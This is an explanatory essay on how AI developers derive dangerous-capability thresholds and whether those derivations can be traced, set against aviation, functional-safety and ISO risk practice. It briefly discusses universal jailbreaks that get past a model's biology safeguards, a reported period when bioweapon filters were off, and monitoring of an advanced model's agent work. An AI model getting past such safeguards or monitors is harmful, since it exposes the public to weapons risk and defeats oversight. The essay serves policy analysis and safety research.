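# How the dangerous-capability thresholds in AI safety policies were derived, and whether the derivations can be traced

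## What is a dangerous-capability threshold, and what does it mean to trace one?

A dangerous-capability threshold, or capability threshold for short, is a description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI model has it. AI developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies they publish on severe risks. The thresholds most often cover helping people to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Developers test their new models for these abilities and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

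OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each area of risk, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give "novices" (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must exceed what those people could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must tighten its security and may not release it without strong safeguards against misuse.

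OpenAI could have written this tier around trained biologists, compared the model with the tools of 2023, or put a figure on "meaningful". Each choice would change the point at which safeguards become compulsory, and so how much risk the public bears before then. Tracing the tier means following a record from its wording back to a level of harm that somebody decided was acceptable. Critics say the companies have published no such record.

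### If-then promises

In a safety framework, a developer promises to hold back any model that reaches a given ability unless certain safeguards are in place. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy, nine of which had set capability thresholds.

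These promises can restrict a company's work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical tier for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. A few lines of policy text had interrupted work on one of the company's most advanced models, so it matters how those lines were derived.

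Governments took up the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK Government, 2024). Each company promised a safety framework stating the threshold at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to the UK Government's announcement, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep a risk below that threshold. Four more companies have since joined.

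A risk threshold states what combination of probability and harm is intolerable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from civil aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Most AI companies responded to the Seoul promise by setting capability thresholds instead. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, gives the reasons. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable because AI lacks the accident history that aircraft have, and new systems may fail in unprecedented ways. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. Capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computing power is.

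That is a fair defence of using capability as a stand-in for risk, but it doesn't establish how much risk a given level of capability represents. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the substitution often ignores outside conditions, such as who is trying to attack and with what means. They argue that developers find it harder to justify how strong safeguards should be when thresholds aren't tied to a concrete harm scenario.

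### Three kinds of number

The figures in a safety framework usually describe something other than its thresholds, so their presence doesn't show that the company has quantified those thresholds. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, used different kinds of numbers in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they are worth distinguishing.

Anthropic wanted to prevent catastrophes, which it described as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" is nearly identical. These figures define the size of an event but not the probability at which the company would consider the risk too high, so they supply only half of a risk threshold.

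Capability thresholds are usually described in words, without numbers. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for misuse was a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, and most tiers since then have also been verbal descriptions. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends this approach as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. Some thresholds do include numbers, notably those for AI research. For example, one way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical tier is by bringing about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024.

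A test cut-off is a score, fixed in advance, that counts as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. For a separate threshold on self-replication, Anthropic chose a 50% success rate on a list of tasks covering the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive without human help. Some companies have published cut-offs with very little explanation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, decided in 2025 that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That figure measures how reliably a model refuses rather than what it can do, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI did not tie it to any specific threat scenario.

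Getting from thousands of deaths to 50% of a task list requires assumptions about attackers, their chances of success, and how the tasks relate to either.

### Uplift, baselines and marginal risk

Tests for misuse commonly measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Testers often express it as a multiple, so if novices complete a laboratory procedure twice as often with the model as without it, the uplift is 2×.

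Testers measure uplift or added risk against a baseline, which is the world without the model. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline in 2023 was the access people already had to things like search engines and textbooks. The more help a baseline assumes people already have, the less a new model can add and the safer it looks.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what its chosen baseline already contains. The idea has a respectable precedent in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But when the baseline moves with each new model, small increases can compound into a large one. If ten successive models each raise the risk by a tenth over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total grows to about 2.6 times its original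 level. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same concern, criticising frameworks that compare new models with earlier AI systems rather than with human or non-AI baselines.

Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons. The same policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the ground that other AI systems pose risks anyway. Anthropic must then publish an analysis of its competitors and, if the argument plays a major role, get approval from its board and from the trust that helps oversee the company.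 A single policy can therefore contain more than one baseline, and a reader has to check which one a given claim relies on.

### The five links

A full derivation of a capability threshold has five links, each of which depends on the one before.

1. An acceptable level of harm. Somebody states a risk threshold, along with a risk acceptance criterion, the rule by which an organisation decides that a risk is tolerable. Campos and colleagues give as an example a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure.
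2. A threat model. This is a description of who might cause the harm with a model, how they would do it, and what stops them now.
3. A risk model, which turns the threat model into estimates of probability and severity. For misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm: the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. They do this with and without AI and take the difference.
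4. A capability threshold, placed at the ability that would push the risk model's result past the acceptable level.
5. A test cut-off, with evidence that the score tracks the ability, and some margin for error.

An example with invented figures shows how the links constrain one another. Suppose ten groups a year try to release a pathogen, each has a 1% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. Expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. If society will accept another 100 expected deaths a year, and the model changes only the chance of success, the threshold has to be an uplift of 1.1×. If the attackers are less competent, with a one in 10,000 chance of success, expected harm without the model falls to 10 deaths a year, and the same allowance of 100 extra deaths permits an uplift of up to 11×. Whether a given uplift is dangerous therefore depends on the other figures.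 A company that announces a limit of 2× or 5× is assuming something about the number of attackers and their skill, even if it hasn't written the assumption down.

Safeguards complicate the fourth link. In Campos and colleagues' framework, which is close to this chain, any two of the tolerable risk, the capability level and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Better safeguards therefore allow a more capable model at the same risk. This may be why the field's terminology is unsettled. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined a capability threshold by capabilities and adequate mitigations together, but acknowledged that the term could also mean capabilities alone, with mitigations as the response. The capabilities-only meaning better fits the if-then form of the companies' promises, but anyone deriving a threshold still has to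 state which safeguards they assume.

### Derivations, justifications and analogies

Engineers call a requirement traceable when they can follow it back to the need that produced it and forward to the test that checks it. Ziosi and colleagues ask that a risk register, the document in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified, also contain the scope and assumptions of the exercise, the methods, and a dated history of changes. By the same standards, the derivation of a capability threshold is traceable if its record lets an outsider follow each step from an acceptable level of harm to the threshold and its test cut-offs. An outsider who thinks an estimate is wrong should be able to find it, replace it with her own, and see where the threshold would move.

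We can roughly tell a derivation from a justification written afterwards by asking whether the threshold would change if the estimates behind it changed. If new intelligence showed that ten times as many groups were seeking pathogens, anyone could work out how much a derived threshold would shift. Someone writing a later justification starts with the threshold and looks for reasons to keep it. Those reasons may be good, but the estimates are so loose that plausible arguments can be made for many different thresholds.

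An analogy is even weaker support for a particular threshold. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic adopted the idea of graduated levels, but this did not determine where each level should begin. It acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover particular existing pathogens, while its own higher levels concerned systems that nobody had built. By 2026 it had stopped using the levels to define what future models would need, because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and it kept them only to describe protections already in place.

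The 166 experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in 2024 generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, but they reached no consensus on how to justify them.

Critics of the companies start from that gap. Anterola and colleagues write that AI companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and that the differences between them make it hard for third parties to compare requirements or verify that a model has crossed a threshold. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, see the problem in the first step. In early 2025 they found no developer that had explicitly set a tolerable level of risk, which left each company to set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to "arbitrary risk tolerances and thresholds" because they think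 a society should decide democratically how much harm it accepts, an objection that better record-keeping by the companies would not answer.

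## What would a traceable derivation contain?

An outsider can trace aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to its source. The limit applies separately to each "failure condition", a dangerous state that one or more faults could produce on a large airliner. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, explains how this limit was derived.

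### One in a billion

The British Civil Aviation Authority began the reasoning in the 1960s, when it was writing standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde. It took severe accidents from all causes to happen about once in a million flight hours. It roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of those, or one in ten million hours, and it decided that systems on the new aircraft should do no worse. Checking that total directly meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, which proved onerous. The regulator therefore assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

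- 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per flight hour from all systems together
- 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition

Only the accident rate and the one-tenth share are data, and the share is imprecise. The figure of 100 is a convention. In *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European version of the guidance, the regulators wrote that they had assumed it "arbitrarily". The equal shares are also a convention, since some catastrophic failures are surely harder to prevent than others.

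The choice of acceptable harm is easy to miss because it leaves the number unchanged. Systems were already causing severe accidents at a rate of roughly one in ten million, and the regulator adopted that as the acceptable rate. The European regulators argued that this "seems reasonable". Accident statistics could not have determined how much harm to accept. If the British had demanded a tenfold improvement, the limit for each condition would now be one in ten billion.

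An article in the magazine Vertical, *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, gives a different account. It puts the accident rate of the 1970s at about four per million hours, again attributes a tenth of accidents to systems, and describes the target of one in ten million as a deliberate fourfold improvement. The regulators' own account deserves more weight. But the two accounts differ on how much harm somebody chose to accept, and because both reach the same limit, nobody could tell from that figure alone which derivation produced it.

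Because the steps are on record, a critic can change one and recalculate the limit. If a modern aircraft has 500 catastrophic failure conditions, the same total allows each only one occurrence in five billion hours. If systems actually caused a fifth of severe accidents, and the regulator accepted that share, the original limit would loosen to one in 500 million hours.

The regulators haven't changed the limit. The FAA says it keeps the values derived for Concorde because aircraft built under the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. It also says the values are not goals for the accident rate. The limit is now supported at least as much by decades of safe flying as by the original arithmetic. An AI developer could use the same arithmetic, but would have no comparable service record to support the result.

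Less severe failures have their own limits. A failure that would seriously injure or kill a small number of people may occur no more than about once in ten million hours, and one that would cause physical distress, possibly with injuries, no more than about once in 100,000 hours. The permitted rate rises a hundredfold with each step down in severity. AI tiers derived this way would also have a separate limit for each level of harm.

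The FAA also asks manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods, and to supply a description that "traces the work leading to the conclusions". If they can't validate an important assumption, they should build in extra caution or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. Besides meeting the one-in-a-billion figure, a design must have no single fault that can cause a catastrophe. If experience shows that a failure does happen, a calculation to the contrary doesn't make the design acceptable.

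The FAA also publishes a list of probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, with a source beside most of them. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, the list includes a probability of one in 100 flights, based on in-service observation, and another of four in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. These differ by a factor of 2,500, but a reader can see which one a manufacturer relied on. For some conditions, such as air colder than −70°C, no accepted data exist, so the manufacturer must assume that the condition is present or justify a lower probability.

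### Working out how much protection is enough

Engineers who design automatic safety equipment, such as a system that shuts a valve before a tank bursts, follow a shorter chain of steps under the international standard IEC 61508. They estimate how often harm would occur without the equipment, decide how often they can tolerate it, and divide the first rate by the second to find how much the equipment must reduce the risk.

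Suppose an unprotected process would cause 0.002 harmful events a year, or one in 500 years, and the tolerable rate is 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years. Dividing the tolerable rate by the unprotected rate gives 0.005, so the protection system may fail on at most 0.5% of the occasions when the process needs it. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels. The table in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists failure probabilities from 0.1% up to 1% under level 2, so this system needs level 2.

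Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the levels also determine how strict engineers should be about hardware, software and procedures, because a calculated failure probability doesn't cover every kind of failure. The levels resemble the tiers in an AI safety framework, which each come with a set of safeguards, except that an engineer can show the division that put a system at level 2.

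An exercise in *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook* starts one step earlier, with a tolerable rate of 0.00001 deaths a year from one hazard. A failure of the process has a one-in-ten chance of killing someone, so the tolerable rate of failures is 0.0001 a year. The process fails 0.05 times a year, so the protection may fail at most 0.2% of the time, which is level 2 again. In the next exercise, ten hazards threaten the same place, so the tolerable rate for each is a tenth as high.

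British regulators did the same thing when they divided by 100. AI developers would have to divide the acceptable risk twice, once among the harms a model might enable and again among the companies that release such models. If five developers each imposed all the risk society would accept, the public would bear five times that amount.

Campos and colleagues observe that tolerable risk, capability and safeguards constrain one another. Engineers using IEC 61508 calculate the safeguard needed from a known danger and a tolerable rate, whereas setting a capability threshold means calculating the danger from the safeguards and a tolerable rate. Both calculations therefore require someone to choose a tolerable rate first, and IEC 61508 gives no specific guidance on what it should be. Lundteigen remarks that setting one is difficult because it implies that some deaths are acceptable.

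### Justifying the limit itself

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has addressed this gap with advice on how organisations choose their limits. Its general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, is worded with "should" throughout (ISO, 2018). At the beginning of a risk assessment, an organisation should specify how much risk it may take, and of what type, taking account of its obligations and stakeholders' views. It should also decide how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how to treat several risks in combination. It should keep these criteria under continual review, and tell decision-makers about the assumptions and exclusions that shaped the analysis.

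ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is stricter about the process. It requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for when a risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify the acceptable levels (ISO, 2019). According to *Medical device risk management by ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, a manufacturer's top management must define a policy on how to establish those criteria. Manufacturers must set criteria that follow the relevant regulations and international standards, and must consider the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns.

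The 2019 edition added a requirement for such a policy because manufacturers had misunderstood the previous edition. The training firm Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019* reports that many had only drawn a risk matrix, a grid that marks each combination of likelihood and severity as acceptable or not. The policy is supposed to explain how the manufacturer arrived at the boundaries in the matrix, so that the criteria follow from the policy.

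A table of tiers and safeguards in an AI company's framework can have the same defect if it shows clearly what the company will do at each tier but not why a tier begins where it does.

ISO 14971 makes it harder for a manufacturer to wait for the results and then declare whatever risk the product carries acceptable. A manufacturer could still satisfy the standard while tolerating more risk than the public would like.

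### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, adapted this practice to AI developers in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. A company would make the uncertain estimate of harm in advance, then assess each new model with a more dependable test of its capabilities.

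In this method, the company first defines a risk threshold, such as a maximum percentage-point increase in the likelihood that criminals use its system to cause a given amount of economic damage. It then builds risk models for that harm. Finally, it looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards.

In the first step, the company has to set the scope by deciding which harms count, over what period, in which places, and how directly the model must have caused them. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would suit the business calendar but could leave out a biological weapon that takes years to develop. The scope also affects how high the limit is. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single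 limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

Someone must then choose the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators in other industries had chosen theirs. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Few systematically analysed costs and benefits. Most appear to have copied a figure from another industry or country, and as a result many regulators allow an individual a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

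Copying established practice gives far less guidance for disasters that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. An AI company that claimed to follow established practice could find a precedent almost anywhere in that range, so it has to record which precedent it chose and why that industry is comparable.

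Benefits can be hard to measure in a cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death by taking the ratio from aviation and using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for AI, because much of the benefit, such as advances in basic science, may never show up in revenue.

They also observed in 2024 that companies seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and to focus less on how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because other obstacles may keep attackers from succeeding. A derivation can therefore loosen a threshold as well as tighten it.

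For now, they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because the risk estimates are so unreliable. A company might calculate that one of its thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, either because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reasons to distrust the calculation. This is sensible, but it also lets a company ignore any result it dislikes, so the derivation stays traceable only if the company records that it overrode the estimate and why.

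Koessler and colleagues recognise a related danger, that risk thresholds reward companies for producing low estimates. They suggest that regulators could check the figures, and that a company could ask different assessors about different stages of an attack so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

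### Building the risk model

The second step of that method takes the most work, and SaferAI has published a six-step procedure for it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed the procedure using cyberattacks but also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

1. Choose the scenarios. There are too many possible attacks to model, so the modellers sort them by attacker, target and method and pick a representative set.
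2. Build a model of each scenario. It has four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes per year, how likely they are to succeed at each stage of the attack, and how much damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate the baseline. The modellers fill in the four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators. These are pieces of evidence about a model, such as its score on a benchmark, that can inform the estimates.
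5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judge how the factors would change for a given score, and give a most likely value and a range for each.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the harm. The output is a spread of possible results in place of a single figure.

Splitting an attack into stages affects the estimate of how dangerous a model is. In a hypothetical attack with four independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the attackers complete the whole attack about 6% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed doubles their chances. A model that raises the chance of success at every stage to 75% makes them about five times as likely to succeed, even though no stage becomes certain. But a test of only the stage that the first model makes certain would rank the second model as less dangerous.

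The last step uses the indicators to translate the threshold into a test cut-off. Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, they are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. If a regulator had set $1 billion as the limit, the developer could use that score as the cut-off.

Such a relationship depends heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on harm directly linked to AI, so they question experts under a structured protocol. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, the team also explored using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Readers could use a record of all this to see which figures are opinions, but the record would not improve those opinions.

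A traceable derivation would let people check its numerical estimates against events. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, someone can look for the error, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to test. Researchers have already used real estimates in calculations of this kind for cyberattacks and pathogens.

### An uplift limit needs a baseline

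Once the risk model has a baseline, finding the permitted uplift takes one line. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe happens B times a year without the model, that society will tolerate an additional A per year, and that the model multiplies the rate by U. The model then adds B × (U − 1) events a year. Setting this equal to A gives the largest permitted uplift:

U = 1 + A/B

All the figures in the table below are invented. The tolerable addition is always 0.001 events a year, or one extra catastrophe in a thousand years.

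| Baseline (events a year) | Permitted uplift | Events a year added by a model with 2× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.2× | 0.005 |
| 0.0005 | 3× | 0.0005 |
| 0.00005 | 21× | 0.00005 |

A model that doubles the rate of catastrophe uses five times the allowance in the top row, half of it in the middle row, and a twentieth in the bottom row. An uplift limit of 2× therefore can't be interpreted without a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and they recommend expressing any added risk in absolute terms.

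An assessor would not know the baseline exactly, and how she handles that uncertainty can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose she thinks the three baselines in the table are equally likely. If she uses the middle one, she permits an uplift of 3×. If she averages them, the baseline is 0.00185 and she permits about 1.5×, because the highest value accounts for most of the average. If she plans for the worst case, which is the highest baseline, she permits 1.2×. Each approach is defensible, so two careful teams with identical estimates could publish quite different limits.

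The uplift in the formula multiplies the number of catastrophes, whereas a laboratory study usually measures how often participants complete a task. Suppose a model doubles attackers' chance of success and also increases the number of attempts by 50% by making the project look feasible. The number of catastrophes triples, which uses up the entire allowance with the middle baseline, but a study of success rates would report an uplift of 2×.

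### What AI can't borrow from aviation

British regulators could begin with an accident rate because aircraft had crashed often enough for them to count. The catastrophes that AI companies worry about are rare or have never happened, and a period without one is weak evidence of how rare they are. With a baseline of 0.005 events a year, the highest in the table, there is a 78% chance of seeing no event in 50 years, and with the lowest baseline the chance is above 99%. Fifty years without an event would therefore be little help in choosing between a permitted uplift of 1.2× and one of 21×. Murray and colleagues conclude only that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk.

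An aircraft is also a bounded system, so its makers can go through its functions one by one and ask what happens if each fails. People can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never imagined, and Koessler and colleagues expect that risk models will, at least at first, cover only a few key scenarios. Adding up the risk from those scenarios underestimates the total risk by an unknown amount.

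The FAA's definition of the outside events that manufacturers must consider excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, and the agency doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors. Misuse thresholds, however, concern intentional acts. Attackers who find one route blocked can look for another, so estimates about them are likely to go out of date sooner than estimates about mechanical failures.

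The FAA doesn't derive every aviation requirement from probabilities, either. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for emergency exits and related equipment, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that it has been unable to define suitable scenarios. People disagree about whether AI developers should follow that example or calculate their thresholds, but the FAA did at least explain why it made the exception.

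### What the record has to hold

An outsider who wanted to check a capability threshold would need nine things from the record.

1. The harm limit and who chose it. The record gives a probability and a severity, over a stated period and area, with the reasons for accepting them. If the limit comes from another industry, the record explains why that industry is comparable.
2. The baseline. The record gives the date and the tools that people already have, including whether other companies' models count among them. It also gives an estimate of how often the harm would occur anyway.
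3. The threat models. The record lists the attackers and methods in the calculation, and also those that the developer considered and left out.
4. The source of each parameter. A reader can tell whether a figure comes from data, expert judgement or convention. "Arbitrarily" is an acceptable entry if it is true. Where the developer has no evidence, it can adopt the FAA's rule and assume the worst until it can justify something better.
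5. Uncertainty. Each estimate has a range, and the record states whether the developer used the middle of the range, the average or the worst case.
6. The safety margin. If a study might understate the true uplift by a factor of 1.5, a limit of 3× calls for a cut-off of 2×. The record also states how much protection the developer assumes its safeguards provide. Lundteigen describes a useful precedent: when engineers add up the layers of protection in a plant, they credit the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.
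7. The link to tests. The record identifies the score that serves as the cut-off, and the evidence that models with that score really have the ability in question.
8. The reviewer. Parts of a biological threat model may be too dangerous to publish, so somebody with no stake in the release has to see the full version and report on it. In aviation the regulator does this before it certifies an aircraft.
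9. Conditions for revision. The developer says in advance what would make it recalculate, such as a real attack, a shift in the baseline, or a test that models have begun to pass easily. Each change carries a date and a reason, so that a reader can tell a threshold that moved because the evidence changed from one that moved because a model was about to cross it.

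## What reasons do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give for their named tiers?

Anthropic has published a long account of why it worries about particular weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic on known weapons

A model reaches the threshold for known weapons when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

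Anthropic doesn't attach a number of deaths to "catastrophic" here. In 2023 it had in mind events that kill thousands. A footnote to the current policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. On a strict reading, a poison that could kill 3,000 people no longer counts. Anthropic may not have meant to make this change, but the amounts of harm implied by the two descriptions are orders of magnitude apart.

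Anthropic gives its reasons for the threshold in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first of a series that its policy requires every three to six months. Anthropic argues that individuals and small groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and that chemical or biological weapons could greatly increase the casualties. A capable enough model could raise novices to the level of experts. Pathogens have caused some of the worst disasters in history, and Anthropic quotes one estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19. Defences against such weapons are hard to build, and an attack might come without warning. Anthropic notes that past attacks with these weapons were rare and killed few people. It cites a "preliminary analysis", published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, as evidence that AI could make attacks materially more likely, but adds that the methods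 remain very uncertain.

Anthropic concludes from this that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk of an attack deserves high priority. That is a good argument for having a threshold in biology, but it helps less in deciding where to put one. How much risk a model adds by significantly helping novices depends on how often attacks would happen anyway. Anthropic doesn't publish that rate, so nobody can check whether the point at which a model significantly helps novices is also the point at which it modestly increases risk.

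Anthropic says more about what it left out. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from this analysis because access to materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does. It gives chemical weapons lower priority than pathogens because a chemical campaign would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. It also names the outside experts it consulted, including the biosecurity group SecureBio. A traceable record needs details like these, which critics can dispute.

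The threat model also explains some of the safeguards. Anthropic expects a novice to need months to make a biological weapon and to ask the model dozens of questions over weeks. It therefore worries most about "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a subject without making the answers worse. It lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help, one of which it has redacted for safety.

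The February report quotes an earlier analysis in which Anthropic expected publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in the previous six months or more. But one day in five is 73 days a year, and calculating the risk would also require an estimate of how many would-be attackers could use those days.

### What "very low" means

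The Risk Reports are the natural place for Anthropic to state how much risk it accepts. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of the policy in similar terms. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it announced that the new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

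In the February report, Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It believed each rating held both for the risk its own models add to that from other developers' models and for the total risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. Neither weapons chapter gives a probability for its rating or a level at which the risk would become unacceptable.

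By August, Anthropic had to revise one of these ratings. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had discovered that the automatic filters meant to block dangerous biology answers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The filters were off for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively raised the known-weapons rating, though to no higher than "low".

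Anthropic deserves credit for changing its rating in response to new evidence. But an outsider can't tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means the risk rose by half or by a factor of 50, and no one can tell how many more months without filters would have raised the rating to "moderate".

Anthropic's rule for accepting risk is that the benefits of its work should exceed the harm to the world. In February it judged that it met this rule because the risks were low. The benefits it lists include published safety research, discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits, and software connections that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It doesn't measure the benefits and harms in a common unit. In a footnote on how it chooses which threats to study, Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and at other times reasons informally. Those estimates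 are what a risk model would contain, and outsiders would learn more from even one published estimate for biological weapons than from the verbal ratings.

A second standard applies only to weapons. Once a model reaches the known-weapons threshold, its developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". In February, Anthropic believed it met this standard, although it was highly uncertain whether its models had reached the threshold.

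Anthropic added stronger safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop such weapons. The February report gives three reasons why the doubt persisted: Anthropic didn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much practical know-how matters, and the company could only test models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The FAA similarly tells manufacturers to assume the worse case when data are missing.

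Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic has used a simpler threshold since Opus 4, requiring the stronger safeguards for any model whose general abilities match or exceed Opus 4's. This rule is easy to apply and errs towards caution. But the threshold is set at Opus 4's level because of a judgement Anthropic made in May 2025 about what it couldn't rule out, and that judgement didn't include an estimate of how much harm Opus 4 would do without safeguards.

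### Rewording the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons twice since introducing it in March 2025. The original covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. By February 2026 it covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, with weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

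Under the wording adopted in May 2026, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic spells this out. With the model, a well-resourced team could carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to releasing it, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes fill in the terms:

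- A well-resourced team has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The small number of specialists is, for example, "hundreds".
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapons could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

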